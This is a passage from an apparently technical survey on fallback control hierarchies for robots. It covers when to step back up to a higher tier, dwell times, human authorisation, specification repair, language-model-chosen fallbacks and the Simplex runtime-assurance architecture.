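When the slot jammed in the warehouse example, M₃ stayed in the state it had just before the jam. Suppose an engineer clears the slot twenty minutes later. By then the robot has moved supplies across the building, but M₃'s state still places it at the slot with two products in its bag. If the software switched tier 3 back on without updating M₃, the controller would choose actions for a situation that no longer exists.

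### What a quiet period shows

If a faulty slot jams on one release in ten, it has a 35% chance of getting through ten releases without a jam, and a 4% chance of getting through thirty. Thirty clean releases are therefore fairly good evidence that the slot no longer jams that often. They are only weak evidence against a jam rate of one in a hundred, because a slot with that rate would pass the same test 74% of the time.

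The robot collects this evidence only if it keeps using the slot. If the tier 2 controller avoids the slot, a week without a jam shows nothing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots reliable and safe in use, similarly notes that an absence of harm in field records may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

Some assumptions are easier to check because the system can measure the relevant conditions from any tier. For example, an underwater vehicle can measure water clarity even when its current strategy doesn't depend on it. For an assumption like "the slot does not jam", the designer may have to add a test, such as an occasional request to the slot when the robot is idle. The lower tier's model has to allow the test to either pass or fail, or a failed test would take the system down another tier.

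D'Ippolito and colleagues' framework lets the system attempt a return at any time, without evidence of this kind, and they suggest using a clock or heuristics to choose the moment. The return itself tests the assumption, because if the assumption is still false, the system may run into another contradiction and step down again.

### Replanning from the tier below

In the 2014 framework, the separate planning process does the following whenever the functional level q is below the top:

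1. It takes the current tier's model, M_q, and the next one up, M_q+1.
2. It finds every state of M_q+1 whose possible future steps M_q could match from where it is now. These are the possible starting states.
3. It looks for a controller that achieves the higher goal from all of these states and takes only actions that C_q permits.
4. If it finds one, and the system has neither acted nor sensed anything new in the meantime, it inserts the controller and the updated model and raises q by one.

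If there are no possible starting states, or no controller works from all of them, nothing changes and the planner can try again later. The system regains one tier at a time, even if it lost several at once, because each inference needs an up-to-date model at the tier directly below.

The list from step 2 can include states that the system isn't in. These extra states can prevent the planner from finding a controller, since the controller has to succeed from every state on the list, but they don't make a controller wrong if the planner does find one. The problem is worst at tier 0, where the model allows everything, so only the sensor readings can shorten the list.

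Any mistake in the lower model also carries over into the list. For example, after the three-place robot's pick-up fails in the west, the tier 2 model places the robot in the middle. A tier 3 controller planned from there would move east once and try to pick up. Even if the wheels now grip perfectly, the robot only reaches the middle, and the pick-up fails again. The system steps down a second time, but the robot now really is in the middle, so the next attempt can succeed.

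The condition in step 4 can keep a busy robot at a lower tier. The laptop needed about three seconds to compute the survey robot's stack. If a robot with a similar planning problem acts or observes something every second, each new controller will be out of date before it is ready. Keeping the lock on the shared record brief lets the robot keep running but doesn't solve this problem. A designer could have the robot plan during a pause, such as while it is charging, or compute controllers in advance for the most likely starting states.

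### Actions that reveal the state

When several starting states are possible, the new controller may begin by testing which one the system is in. In D'Ippolito and colleagues' example of the three-place robot, the new tier 3 controller can start by trying to put an object down. In the tier 3 map, this succeeds only in the west, so the robot is in the west if it succeeds and in the middle or the east if it fails. (The paper's text says the result shows whether the robot is in the east, which doesn't match its map.) The planner adds such actions automatically because the controller must work from every possible state.

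Suppose the robot picked up a product in the east and then moved west once while at tier 2. It could be in the middle, or it could have overshot to the west. The new controller tries to put the product down:

- If this succeeds, the robot is in the west and has completed the delivery.
- If it fails, the robot is in the middle, so it moves west and tries again.

The robot could also skip the test. In the tier 3 map, a robot already in the west stays there when it tries to move west, so two moves west always end in the west. This establishes the robot's location without determining where it started.

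The lower tiers still restrict what the robot can try. Tier 1 forbids putting down with empty hands, and tier 2 forbids it in the east. Right after a failed pick-up, the robot holds nothing, so it can't use the put-down test. The designer should check that the lower tiers allow at least one useful test, or the robot may have no way to work out its state.

The conclusion drawn from a test also depends on the model used to interpret it. In the tier 1 model, a put-down can fail even in the west. If one does, the tier 3 controller wrongly infers that the robot is somewhere else.

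### What the guarantee covers after a return

Let α be the part of the run up to the return and β the part after it. If β fits the updated model of tier 3, then β satisfies the goals of tiers 0 to 3. However, the whole run, α followed by β, may still violate the tier 3 goal.

How much this limit matters depends on the goal. If tier 3 guarantees every delivery within six actions, a delivery the robot missed at tier 2 stays missed. If the goal is to keep delivering orders for ever, a bad stretch at the start makes no difference, because the goal depends only on whether deliveries continue afterwards.

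A goal without a deadline is also guaranteed only if the assumption holds for the rest of the run. If the assumption holds for an hour and then fails again, the theorem doesn't guarantee even one delivery during that hour. With a six-action limit, the robot completes a delivery whenever the assumption holds for at least six actions after the robot returns to the tier. A tier whose assumption is likely to fail and recover often should therefore have a goal with a deadline.

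The lower goals are better protected. The new tier 3 controller takes only actions that C₂ permits, so in the discrete model the system keeps meeting the tier 2 goal however many times it returns to tier 3, as long as the tier 2 assumption holds. A mistaken return can still waste time.

### Strengthening a requirement by optimisation

Chu and colleagues avoid the outdated model by keeping a single environment model and changing the requirement instead. The designer sets two limits for each requirement, and the current requirement always lies between them. For the underwater vehicle, the limits are 5 and 15 seconds for regaining sight of the pipeline, and 100 and 50 newtons of thrust.

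When conditions improve, the software looks for the strictest requirement it can meet. It uses the margin score ρ introduced earlier and solves

maximise ρ(current requirement) − ρ(new requirement),

where the predicted run has to satisfy the new requirement. A stricter requirement leaves less margin and so has a lower score. For example, suppose the current requirement is 50 newtons and the model predicts that thrust will stay at or above 80. The margin is 30 newtons, and the software can raise the requirement to just under 80. It chooses the vehicle's actions in the same calculation, using mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Stepping down is the mirror-image problem.

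This allows a partial return. As the water clears, the limit for regaining sight of the pipeline might go from 15 seconds to 9 and then to 5. A hierarchy with only two tiers, at 15 and 5 seconds, would have to stay at 15 until 5 was achievable.

The software still needs a trigger for trying to step back up. Ideally, it would frequently check whether it could meet the requirement whatever the environment did, but that would take too much computation. Chu and colleagues instead have it wait for "restoration events" from a list, such as better visibility or a repaired thruster, so the designer has to decide what counts as evidence that conditions have improved.

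They tested the method in 100 randomly generated scenarios, which varied the timing of failures, the visibility, the number of working thrusters, and the positions of the vehicle and the pipeline. The baseline was TOMASys, an adaptation framework that responds to each problem with predefined actions.

| | Requirement adaptation | TOMASys |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of pipeline inspected | 86.10 m | 49.63 m |
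| Standard deviation | 36.68 m | 23.30 m |

The difference is about 36 metres, which is eight times its standard error if each method ran once in every scenario, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The spread of Chu and colleagues' method is slightly smaller relative to the average, at 43% against 47%, although they describe it as slightly worse.

The method also scored higher on "cumulative utility", by 26.9 points for the visibility requirement and 24.3 for thrust. This is weaker evidence than the distance inspected, because the score measures how far the vehicle exceeded the minimum requirements, which is close to what the method optimises.

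Neither result shows how much the changing requirements contributed. When the TOMASys vehicle lost sight of the pipeline, it dived a fixed distance, while the new method predicted the effects of different actions and chose the best. Chu and colleagues credit both this planning and the flexible requirements. They didn't test a version that planned its actions but kept the requirements fixed, which would have separated the two effects.

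The calculations added an average of 0.35 seconds to each 0.5-second control cycle. Chu and colleagues noticed no delays, but that average leaves little spare time for a slower computer or a more complex model. The solver failed to find a solution in fewer than 2% of adaptation cycles, for which they suggest a simple fallback.

They also say the method isn't well suited to hard safety requirements, such as avoiding collisions, because nobody should relax these during operation. In a fallback hierarchy, such requirements could go into a low tier that this method doesn't change.

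### Separate thresholds and repeated readings

If conditions stay close to the limit, a system that steps back up as soon as they look good may switch back and forth repeatedly. A warehouse robot might start one complete order after another without finishing any. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster version of this problem in safety filters, which correct a controller's commands near the edge of the safe region. Small fluctuations there can repeatedly turn the correction on and off, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the actuators.

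A common way to prevent repeated switching is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for stepping down and stepping up. An underwater vehicle could step down when visibility falls below 5 metres and step up only when it exceeds 8. If the true visibility is 5 metres and readings vary by a metre either way, a single threshold at 5 could cause a switch at almost every reading. With separate thresholds, the vehicle steps down once and stays there. But it also stays down if visibility then holds steady at 7 metres, even though it would not have stepped down at that visibility.

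The size of the gap can put a limit on how often the system switches. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, studied a supervisor that chooses among m controllers. It scores each one by how badly the corresponding model has recently predicted the system, and switches only when the active controller's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest. Apart from a limited number of extra switches, the average time between switches is then at least

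ln(1 + h) / (m·r),

where r is the rate at which the score forgets old errors. With two controllers and r = 0.1 per second, a 10% margin gives an average of about half a second, and a 100% margin gives 3.5 seconds.

The system can also wait for several "clear" readings in a row before stepping back up. Suppose that while the assumption is still broken, each reading has a 20% chance of being a false "clear". If the readings are independent, the chance that four in a row are all wrong is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But the system keeps taking readings for as long as it is at the lower tier, so the chance that it steps up too early grows over time. The table assumes one reading per second and a 90% chance of a "clear" reading once the assumption holds again.

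| Clear readings required in a row | Average time to a false return | Average time to a correct return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| 4 | 13 minutes | 5.2 seconds |
| 6 | 5.4 hours | 8.8 seconds |

Going from four readings to six delays a correct return by less than four seconds and makes false returns 25 times rarer. As with repeated alarms, this works only if the errors are independent. If a dirty sensor accounts for 5 percentage points of the 20% error rate and reads "clear" every time, repeated readings can't bring the error below 5%. Readings from a different kind of sensor would help more than extra readings from the same one.

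### Minimum dwell time

A minimum dwell time is a period after a switch during which the system cannot switch again. One reason to require it is that switching can make a physical system unstable, even if each controller would be stable on its own.

The theory of switched systems, which studies systems that change between several sets of dynamics, gives a bound on how long the wait needs to be. Each controller gets a measure V of how far the system is from the state that it should settle in, similar to an amount of energy. Two numbers then matter:

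- λ is the rate at which V shrinks while a controller is active.
- μ is the largest factor by which the measure can jump at a switch, because the new controller measures distance differently.

After t seconds and N switches,

V(t) ≤ μᴺ · e^(−λt) · V(0) = e^(N·ln μ − λt) · V(0).

If at least τ seconds pass between switches, N is at most about t/τ. The exponent is then about (ln μ/τ − λ)·t, which is negative when

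τ > ln(μ)/λ.

Hespanha and Morse proved that a long enough dwell time exists but didn't print this formula, which follows from the conditions they set. (They write the decay rate of V as 2λ₀, so λ here is twice their λ₀.)

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the bound is (ln 4)/0.5, or about 2.8 seconds. If the system switches every 4 seconds, V is multiplied by at most 4·e⁻², or 0.54, per switch, and the system settles. If it switches every 2 seconds, the factor could be as high as 1.47, so the argument doesn't guarantee stability. The system might still be stable, because the bound is calculated for the worst jump at every switch.

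Hespanha and Morse showed that the time between switches needs to be long enough only on average. This is useful in a fallback hierarchy because a step down often can't wait. The time at the lower tier then has to compensate for both the switch down and the switch back up. If the system might step down again immediately after returning, the designer should require about 5.5 seconds at the lower tier instead of 2.8.

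An average still allows bursts of switches, which can be dangerous. Three quick switches with μ = 4 could multiply V by 64 before it starts to shrink. The system would settle eventually, but a robot might hit a wall before it does.

The bound also depends on whether the dwell time is fixed or average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example in which a certain minimum time between switches guarantees stability, but the same time on average does not. It also shows that conditions like those of Hespanha and Morse can require a longer wait than is necessary with a fixed dwell time. A designer who uses a fixed timer may therefore be able to shorten it with a more detailed analysis, but shouldn't reuse the shorter value as an average dwell time.

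The calculation assumes that every controller is stable and steers the system toward the same resting state. It applies to two controllers that keep a robot on the same path, but it doesn't directly cover tiers that send the robot to different places, or a higher-tier controller that becomes unstable when its assumption breaks.

Long dwell times can cancel out the benefit of returning. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, combined a learned controller with a slower, safer one for a delivery robot. They set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest that the safer controller took to settle in their simulations from starting states within its safe region. On a track with square corners, the learned controller alone averaged 0.730 m/s but strayed 1.375 metres from the path, beyond the 1-metre limit. The combination stayed within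 the limit but averaged 0.492 m/s, almost the same as the 0.490 m/s of the safer controller alone. At that speed, the robot covers about 6 metres during the dwell time, most of the way to the next corner. Jäger and colleagues attributed the low speed to the long dwell time and a cautious estimate of the safe region.

Their 2026 design replaces the timer with a condition on the robot's state. The learned controller takes over again once V is below a set fraction of its value at the edge of a region where they proved the safer controller stable, so the robot waits only as long as it needs to settle.

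### Who authorises the return

The more harm a mistaken return would do, the surer the system should be before it returns. If a correct return gains B and a mistaken one loses C, returning gains more than it loses on average when the probability that the assumption holds is greater than C/(B + C). Suppose a correct return gives 30 minutes of full service. A probability of just over 6% is enough if a mistaken return wastes 2 minutes, but the probability has to exceed 94% if a mistaken return would damage the gripper and put the robot out of action for eight hours.

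Automatic return suits the first case, especially when the system can measure the assumption directly and conditions change often. Requiring human approval there would be slow and tedious. If 50 warehouse robots each step down four times in an eight-hour shift, someone has to approve a return about every two and a half minutes, and will probably soon stop checking carefully.

An automatic return needs a limit on attempts. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that repeated recovery attempts can add wear, delay and work for staff. A designer could double the wait after each failed return, from one minute to two and then four, and call a person after the fifth failure.

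Human approval makes more sense when a mistake could injure someone or the robot can't check the assumption itself. For example, an engineer may know that a slot has been repaired when the robot's sensors don't show it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends resuming only after the problem has been resolved and an authorized person or system has renewed permission. It describes people as better suited to ambiguous or high-consequence decisions if they have enough time. When control passes to a person, the system should show them its current state and task, the hazard it detected, its limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond.

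Approval adds little if the person sees only the same "clear" reading the software would have acted on. Approval can also go out of date, just as a new controller can. If the robot detects another jam after the engineer approves the return, it should ask again.

The remaining option is to stay at the lower tier until the task ends or someone inspects the system, as some airliners' flight controls do for the rest of a flight after certain failures. This suits permanent damage, unexplained failures, and tasks that are nearly finished. It also makes testing easier, because a system that starts at tier 3 and never steps up can change tiers at most three times in a run. If it can step back up, the number of possible switching sequences is unlimited.

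If the monitor often gives false alarms, a robot that never steps back up loses much of its time in the top tier. The monitor in the earlier example gave a false alarm every 1,000 seconds on average, so such a robot would typically lose its top tier within the first 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. The designer could let the robot step back up automatically when a second sensor contradicts the alarm, and require an inspection otherwise.

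## Handling violations that no tier foresaw

A designer writes every tier before the robot starts work, so a hierarchy covers only the weakenings that the designer thought of. Suppose a burst pipe closes the aisle between the supply area and the storage slots in the warehouse. Every tier above tier 0 assumes that the robot can make this trip, so the closure alone drops the system to tier 0, where it stops acting. The robot could still deliver whatever is already in the slots, but no tier includes that goal.

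Researchers have proposed three remedies that work on different timescales. The designer can build one controller in advance whose performance falls only as far as the environment departs from the assumptions. Engineers can rewrite the specification after a violation and compute a new controller. Or the robot can query a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad text and image data, to choose a response within seconds.

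### One controller that degrades in proportion

In their 2014 paper on assumptions, Bloem and colleagues set out four demands on a synthesized controller:

- Be correct: meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- Don't be lazy: when the assumptions fail, still meet the guarantees as well as possible.
- Never give up: where no strategy can force success, keep trying, because the environment may not do its worst.
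- Cooperate: let the environment keep its assumptions, and help it where possible.

The flight control example shows the difference between being lazy and giving up. A controller that serves 101 planes a little more slowly is not lazy. A controller gives up if it stops trying because it couldn't handle 101 simultaneous emergencies, even though only two of the planes have one.

Ordinary synthesis meets only the first demand. The table shows the possible outcomes' scores under three views of the problem. Only the order of the scores within a column matters.

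| Assumption | Guarantee | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fails | Met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Fails | Missed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Holds | Missed | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The standard view treats three of the outcomes as equally good. In the cooperative view, a controller that will miss its goal makes matters worse if it also breaks the assumption.

None of the methods in the survey met all four demands, though some come close on one. For hopeless situations, one approach is to look for a strategy that no other strategy dominates, meaning that no alternative does at least as well against every environment and better against some. Another method works out in advance how a hostile environment could force a failure. It hands over to a human operator only if the real environment is behaving that way, and does so a set number of steps before the failure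 could occur.

One way to make "don't be lazy" precise is to require that finitely many environment failures cause only finitely many system failures. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues built this rule into a synthesis tool in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012). In a version of the earlier two-client example, the rule excludes the controller that grants nothing after one double request. The tool instead produces a controller, called an arbiter, that drops one of the two requests and recovers.

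To get this result, the tool adds the missing transitions to the model, so that any state can follow any other, and marks each added transition as an error by the environment or by the system. It then looks for a controller that meets the original specification and also satisfies

□◇(system error) → □◇(environment error).

The system may keep making errors for ever only if the environment does too. The extra condition is expensive:

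| Clients | Circuit size, ordinary (lines of code) | Circuit size, robust | Time, ordinary | Time, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 501 | 0.04 s | 0.15 s |
| 5 | 324 | 5,614 | 0.18 s | 11 s |
| 10 | 1,072 | 90,215 | 0.81 s | 58 minutes |
| 15 | 2,215 | 6.2 million | 3.3 s | 7.3 hours |

In simulation, the robust arbiters usually made at most one error after each environment error, but the rule doesn't require this. A robot that drops a thousand parcels after one glitch satisfies it, and if a slot jams once a week for ever, the rule allows the robot to fail every day. Other definitions in the 2014 survey are quantitative. One limits the ratio of system errors to environment errors. Another requires the system to meet every guarantee as long as at most k violations occur between quiet periods long enough for it to recover.

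Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022), in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, used a logic with five truth values in place of two. For the statement "p always holds", the values are:

| Value | What happens in the run |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p holds at every step |
| 0111 | p holds at every step from some point on |
| 0011 | p holds again and again |
| 0001 | p holds at least once |
| 0000 | p never holds |

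A specification "if A then G" is fully true when G's truth value is at least as high as A's. For example, suppose the specification is "if the slot always works, every order is always complete". If the slot fails a few times and then works for good, some orders may be incomplete, but from some point on every order must be complete. If the slot only works now and then, complete orders must still keep occurring.

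Earlier synthesis for this logic aimed for a fixed value and didn't require strategies to exceed it when they could. In an example from Nayak and colleagues, the best value that the system can force is 0011. If the environment picks the less harmful of two moves during play, the system can reach a place where p holds forever, which gives the value 0111. An ordinary strategy may go back to the start instead, because its choice there doesn't affect the worst case, in which the environment never picks that move. What Nayak and colleagues call an adaptive strategy goes to the place where p holds forever, because it forces the best value still available after any history.

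To build one, their method makes a monitor and a game for each truth value and solves all the games. The system then always follows the strategy for the highest value it can currently force. The result resembles a five-level hierarchy that a tool derives from one formula. Unlike a functional level, the value that the system can force never falls during a run, and it can rise at most four times. A "strongly adaptive" strategy, which doesn't always exist, also prefers routes that give the environment more chances to make mistakes. Computing either kind takes doubly exponential time, no worse than ordinary synthesis from temporal logic.

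Proportional degradation has the advantage that the designer doesn't have to rank assumptions and the system doesn't have to detect violations or switch. But these methods only handle unexpected behaviour of things already in the model. The RATSY arbiter can cope with any pattern of requests from its two clients, but a controller whose model has no variable for aisles cannot detect a closed one. The methods also measure damage by how often a rule fails, regardless of which failures matter to the owner.

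### Rewriting the specification after a violation

Georgescu and colleagues start from a specification and a recorded run that broke one of its assumptions. They look for a new specification whose assumptions allow the run, whose guarantees are no stronger than before, and for which a controller exists.

Their main example is another arbiter, this time for a data bus that two devices share. A third party can lock the bus. The specification has one assumption and four guarantees:

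- Assumption: the bus is always active, □a.
- Guarantees 1 and 2: each device that requests access eventually gets it.
- Guarantee 3: while the bus is inactive, nobody gets access.
- Guarantee 4: the two devices never have access at the same time.

When the bus was inactive at the first step, an earlier repair method by Buckworth and colleagues (2023) deleted both the assumption and guarantee 3. The resulting arbiter ignores the lock and may grant access to a locked bus.

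Weakening "always active" to "active again and again", □◇a, would have been enough. Guarantees 1 and 2 have no deadline, so the arbiter can wait until the bus is active and grant access then. All four guarantees still hold, though they wouldn't if requests needed an answer at the next step. But if somebody locks the bus permanently, the arbiter waits forever without raising an alarm, as with any liveness assumption.

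The algorithm searches for such repairs as follows:

1. Find the assumptions that the recorded run violates.
2. Generate weaker versions of each. The tool can add a condition to the "if" part of a rule, add an alternative to the "then" part, or replace "immediately" with "eventually".
3. Check whether a controller exists for the original guarantees under any of the new assumptions. If so, combine the best candidates and stop.
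4. Otherwise, work out how the environment could now defeat the system, and extract sample runs in which it does.
5. Weaken the guarantees in the same three ways until they permit those runs, and check again. Repeat until a controller exists.

The search always ends, because a finite set of variables allows only finitely many different rules of this form.

The search usually finds many repairs, so Georgescu and colleagues need a way to choose. If two repairs have the same assumptions, they prefer the one with stronger guarantees. If two have the same guarantees, they prefer the one with stronger assumptions, contrary to the usual advice to assume as little as possible. They argue that one observed violation gives little evidence about the environment, and that a large weakening in the wrong direction may leave no way to weaken the assumptions further, so that a later repair has to sacrifice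 a guarantee. This argument is strongest when each repair starts from the previous one. It is weaker when the designer keeps the original specification and every recorded violation, because each new repair can then start from the original.

The arbiter example shows a drawback of this preference. The algorithm's final answer contains □◇a but adds a second assumption, that the bus is active whenever any device is requesting or has access. The recorded run fits this assumption because no device was requesting anything when the bus was inactive. The next time somebody locks the bus during a request, the new specification will fail as well, though □◇a alone would have covered that case.

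The algorithm leaves some choices between guarantees to the owner because logic alone can't settle them. For example, a mine pump has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and its designer assumed that high water and methane would never occur together. If they do, the pump can't follow both rules, and choosing which one to give up requires knowing that methane explodes.

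Georgescu and colleagues tested the algorithm on five small specifications and compared it with a baseline that deletes the violated assumptions and then deletes as few guarantees as possible.

| Case study | Specifications explored | Deleting rules | Weakening rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | 831 | Loses the rule about inactive buses | Keeps every guarantee |
| Lift | 21 | Keeps every guarantee | Keeps every guarantee |
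| Mine pump | 4,571 | Loses either the water rule or the methane rule | Weakens the methane rule |
| Traffic light, one road | 12 | Loses the rule that the road keeps clearing | Keeps every guarantee |
| Traffic light, two roads | 21 | Keeps every guarantee | Keeps every guarantee |

By their criteria, weakening is the better approach in all five cases. In the lift and two-road cases, though, its only advantage is that it keeps stronger assumptions. The baseline shows that the system never needed the violated assumptions in those two cases, so an engineer might well prefer the simpler specification.

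The mine pump is the most troubling result. The paper's comparison lists its guarantees as unchanged, but the printed solution allows the pump to run after a methane reading if methane and high water are both present at the next step. The new assumption is that methane and high water never coincide while the pump is on, but the controller decides whether the pump is on. If both dangers appear with the pump off, the controller leaves it off, and both then clear, the water rule requires the pump to be on at the next step and the methane rule requires it to be off. The controller can avoid this conflict only by switching the pump on as soon as both dangers appear, which makes the assumption false and releases the controller from every guarantee. Like the coach who injures a player, the controller breaks its own assumption, and here running the pump in methane could blow up the mine. Someone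 should check any automatic repair for assumptions that mention the system's own actions.

The search is also too slow to run during operation, as Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest predicting likely violations and computing the repairs beforehand. Each repair has weaker assumptions and equal or weaker guarantees, so it would in effect be a proposed new tier, which the designer would still have to make compatible with the existing ones.

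A repair can also give the robot new skills and leave its goal unchanged. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, relax the broken assumption to fit what the robot observed, then search for new skills that would make the task achievable again. A skill here is a basic action with known preconditions and results, such as pushing a box out of the way. They demonstrated the method on a mobile robot with an arm in a factory-like setting. For the closed aisle, the search might find a skill for driving around through the loading bay, which would keep the original goal achievable. The robot must still be physically able to perform any skill the search finds.

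### Swapping in the new controller

A newly computed controller is normally designed to start from an initial state, such as a lift at the ground floor or a pump that is off, but the running system is in some other state. The return procedure in the fixed stack handles this by accepting only controllers that stay within what the lower tiers permit. A controller for a rewritten specification might not stay within what the old one permits.

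*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) treats the changeover between missions as a separate synthesis problem. The designer supplies the old mission, the new mission and a rule for the transition. The tool then computes a controller that can take over in any state the old controller might have reached and bring the system to a state from which it can achieve the new mission.

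Suppose a drone is photographing fields when a new mission arrives with a no-fly zone, and the drone is already inside it. No controller can satisfy the rule "never be in the zone", because the drone is already breaking it. The designer could instead require the drone to leave the zone without taking photographs, and apply the rule once it is out. If, from some states, the battery might run out before the drone leaves, the tool reports that no safe changeover exists, and the old mission continues while the designer reconsiders.

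Zudaire and colleagues flew several missions on real and simulated drones. Their architecture can also connect new sensor and actuator software during the change. The method suits a planned update better than an emergency, because after a violation the old controller has lost its guarantee and the system needs a safe behavior to run while the tool computes. A low tier of the existing hierarchy is the obvious candidate.

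### Fallbacks chosen by a foundation model

Some hazards don't violate any tier's assumptions. If none of a delivery drone's models has a variable for fire, they all classify a burning roof as an acceptable landing site, and the system stays at its top tier. Designers can't list every such hazard in advance, but a model trained on much of the internet can predict reasonably well what fire does.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that pairs a fast anomaly detector with a slower large language model. The detector converts a description of each scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with embeddings from earlier uneventful operation. If none of them is similar, the detector raises an alarm. The language model then takes the scene description and a short list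 of fallbacks, and either selects a fallback or lets the robot carry on.

The judge may take seconds to answer, and the drone must keep flying in the meantime, so AESOP plans several trajectories at every moment. One continues the mission, and each of the others ends within T time steps in a recovery region where the drone can stay safely, such as an empty field. The recovery trajectories are identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time that the judge may take. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch, which usually means slowing down, so every fallback offered to the judge is still reachable when the answer arrives.

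Sinha and colleagues proved that the robot then reaches the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays within its physical limits on the way. The proof assumes an accurate model of the robot's motion, a feasible plan at the start and an answer from the judge within K steps. It doesn't cover whether the detector notices the hazard or whether the judge chooses well.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the region that the language model chose. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the time the model took to decide succeeded in 23%, and one that started planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. These figures measure whether the drone could carry out a decision, not whether the decision was right. In a separate test of the decisions, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones.

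Reaching that accuracy took much longer than the simulations allowed. They gave the judge 1.5 seconds, but in the hardware timing tests, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning took 18.9 seconds on average, and the weaker GPT-3.5 took 3.1. A drone that can hover may be able to wait 19 seconds, but a fast vehicle often can't keep all its options available that long. The proof no longer applies if the answer comes late, and Sinha and colleagues left the choice of a default action to future work.

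The fast detector took about 0.05 seconds, including object recognition. It depends heavily on what the robot has seen before. In a driving simulation, a version that compared camera images directly gave false alarms on 5% of normal scenes. This rose to 57% when the stored images came only from other routes, because unfamiliar streets looked anomalous.

In AESOP, engineers still supply the recovery regions. FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), finds them itself. During normal flight, it occasionally uses a vision-language model to find places in the camera image that match a general description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and stores their coordinates. Another model lists about ten kinds of danger, such as being near people or high temperatures. When an alarm comes,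 a conventional planner looks for a path to a stored place that avoids anything whose description is too close to one of these dangers. The planner doesn't have to wait for the slow models because they have already run.

Descriptions of combinations matter here. A ladder is harmless, and so is a person, but a person on a ladder is someone a walking robot could knock down. Ganai and colleagues tested how well the system told safe descriptions from unsafe ones, averaging its accuracy on the two kinds:

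| Method | Boat (synthetic) | Road vehicle (synthetic) | Walking robot (real data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| Best of three language models asked on the spot | 83% | 86% | 87% |

With the right embedding model, FORTRESS beats the slower language models in every test. But the right model varies by test, and the best one for boats is mediocre for the walking robot. Even Qwen2 missed 18% of the unsafe descriptions in the real data. A proof shows that the robot's actual path stays within the planner's limits, given suitable margins, but the accuracy of those limits depends on the embeddings.

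Ships are a more forgiving setting, and regulators have begun to specify what their fallbacks must do. The draft international code for autonomous ships requires a vessel that leaves its operating limits to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator. A human must be able to take control immediately, and the system may not change the voyage plan without approval. But early trials with inland vessels suggest that a human needs more than 20 seconds to take over even in simple situations, and surveys of merchant crews suggest it takes minutes.

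*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to fill that gap. It finds open water in a camera image, draws a set of numbered short paths on it, and has a vision-language model pick one or hold position. The operator can override the choice with a joystick at any time. On 40 harbour scenes, the system's choices agreed with human judgement more often than rules based on geometry alone did, and it kept a greater distance from fires. Models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. In a trial on the water, the whole chain worked, from alarm to human takeover.

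The most reassuring part of this design is that the model can choose only from prepared paths. Even if it chooses badly, the vessel makes only a short move over what the camera system classifies as open water. If the image analysis is right, the vessel won't steer into a quay, but it could still head towards a diver, which only the model can prevent, by interpreting the flag correctly.

A designer could use the same restriction inside a fallback hierarchy. Where a tier's controller permits several actions, a foundation model could choose among them, replacing the random choice in D'Ippolito and colleagues' implementation. A bad choice might waste time, but it wouldn't break the tier's guarantee as long as the tier's model holds. If the foundation model answered late, the software could pick at random instead. With the aisle closed, though, the only remaining controller is tier 0's, which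 permits every action, so the robot's safety depends entirely on the foundation model's judgement.

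## How runtime assurance with a verified backup compares

Each controller in a fallback hierarchy is correct for its own model, but that model may not fit the world. On many robots, though, the best controller is a neural network or a large third-party program that nobody can prove correct in any model. Runtime assurance lets such a controller run under a monitor, which overrides it before the system leaves the states from which a simple, verified backup can keep it safe.

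### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified backup, and a decision module that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while the system was running.

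Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the idea with a sorting problem in which a programmer has verified a slow program but can't verify a fast, complicated one. The computer runs the fast program under a timer, lets it rearrange items but not change them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct however bad the fast program is.

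This is close to a recovery block and has the same limitation for robots, which can't undo a bad action. It is also often impossible to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha therefore proposed an easier check, made before the command takes effect, of whether it would leave the system in a state that the backup can handle. If it would, the command goes through even if it isn't the right one.

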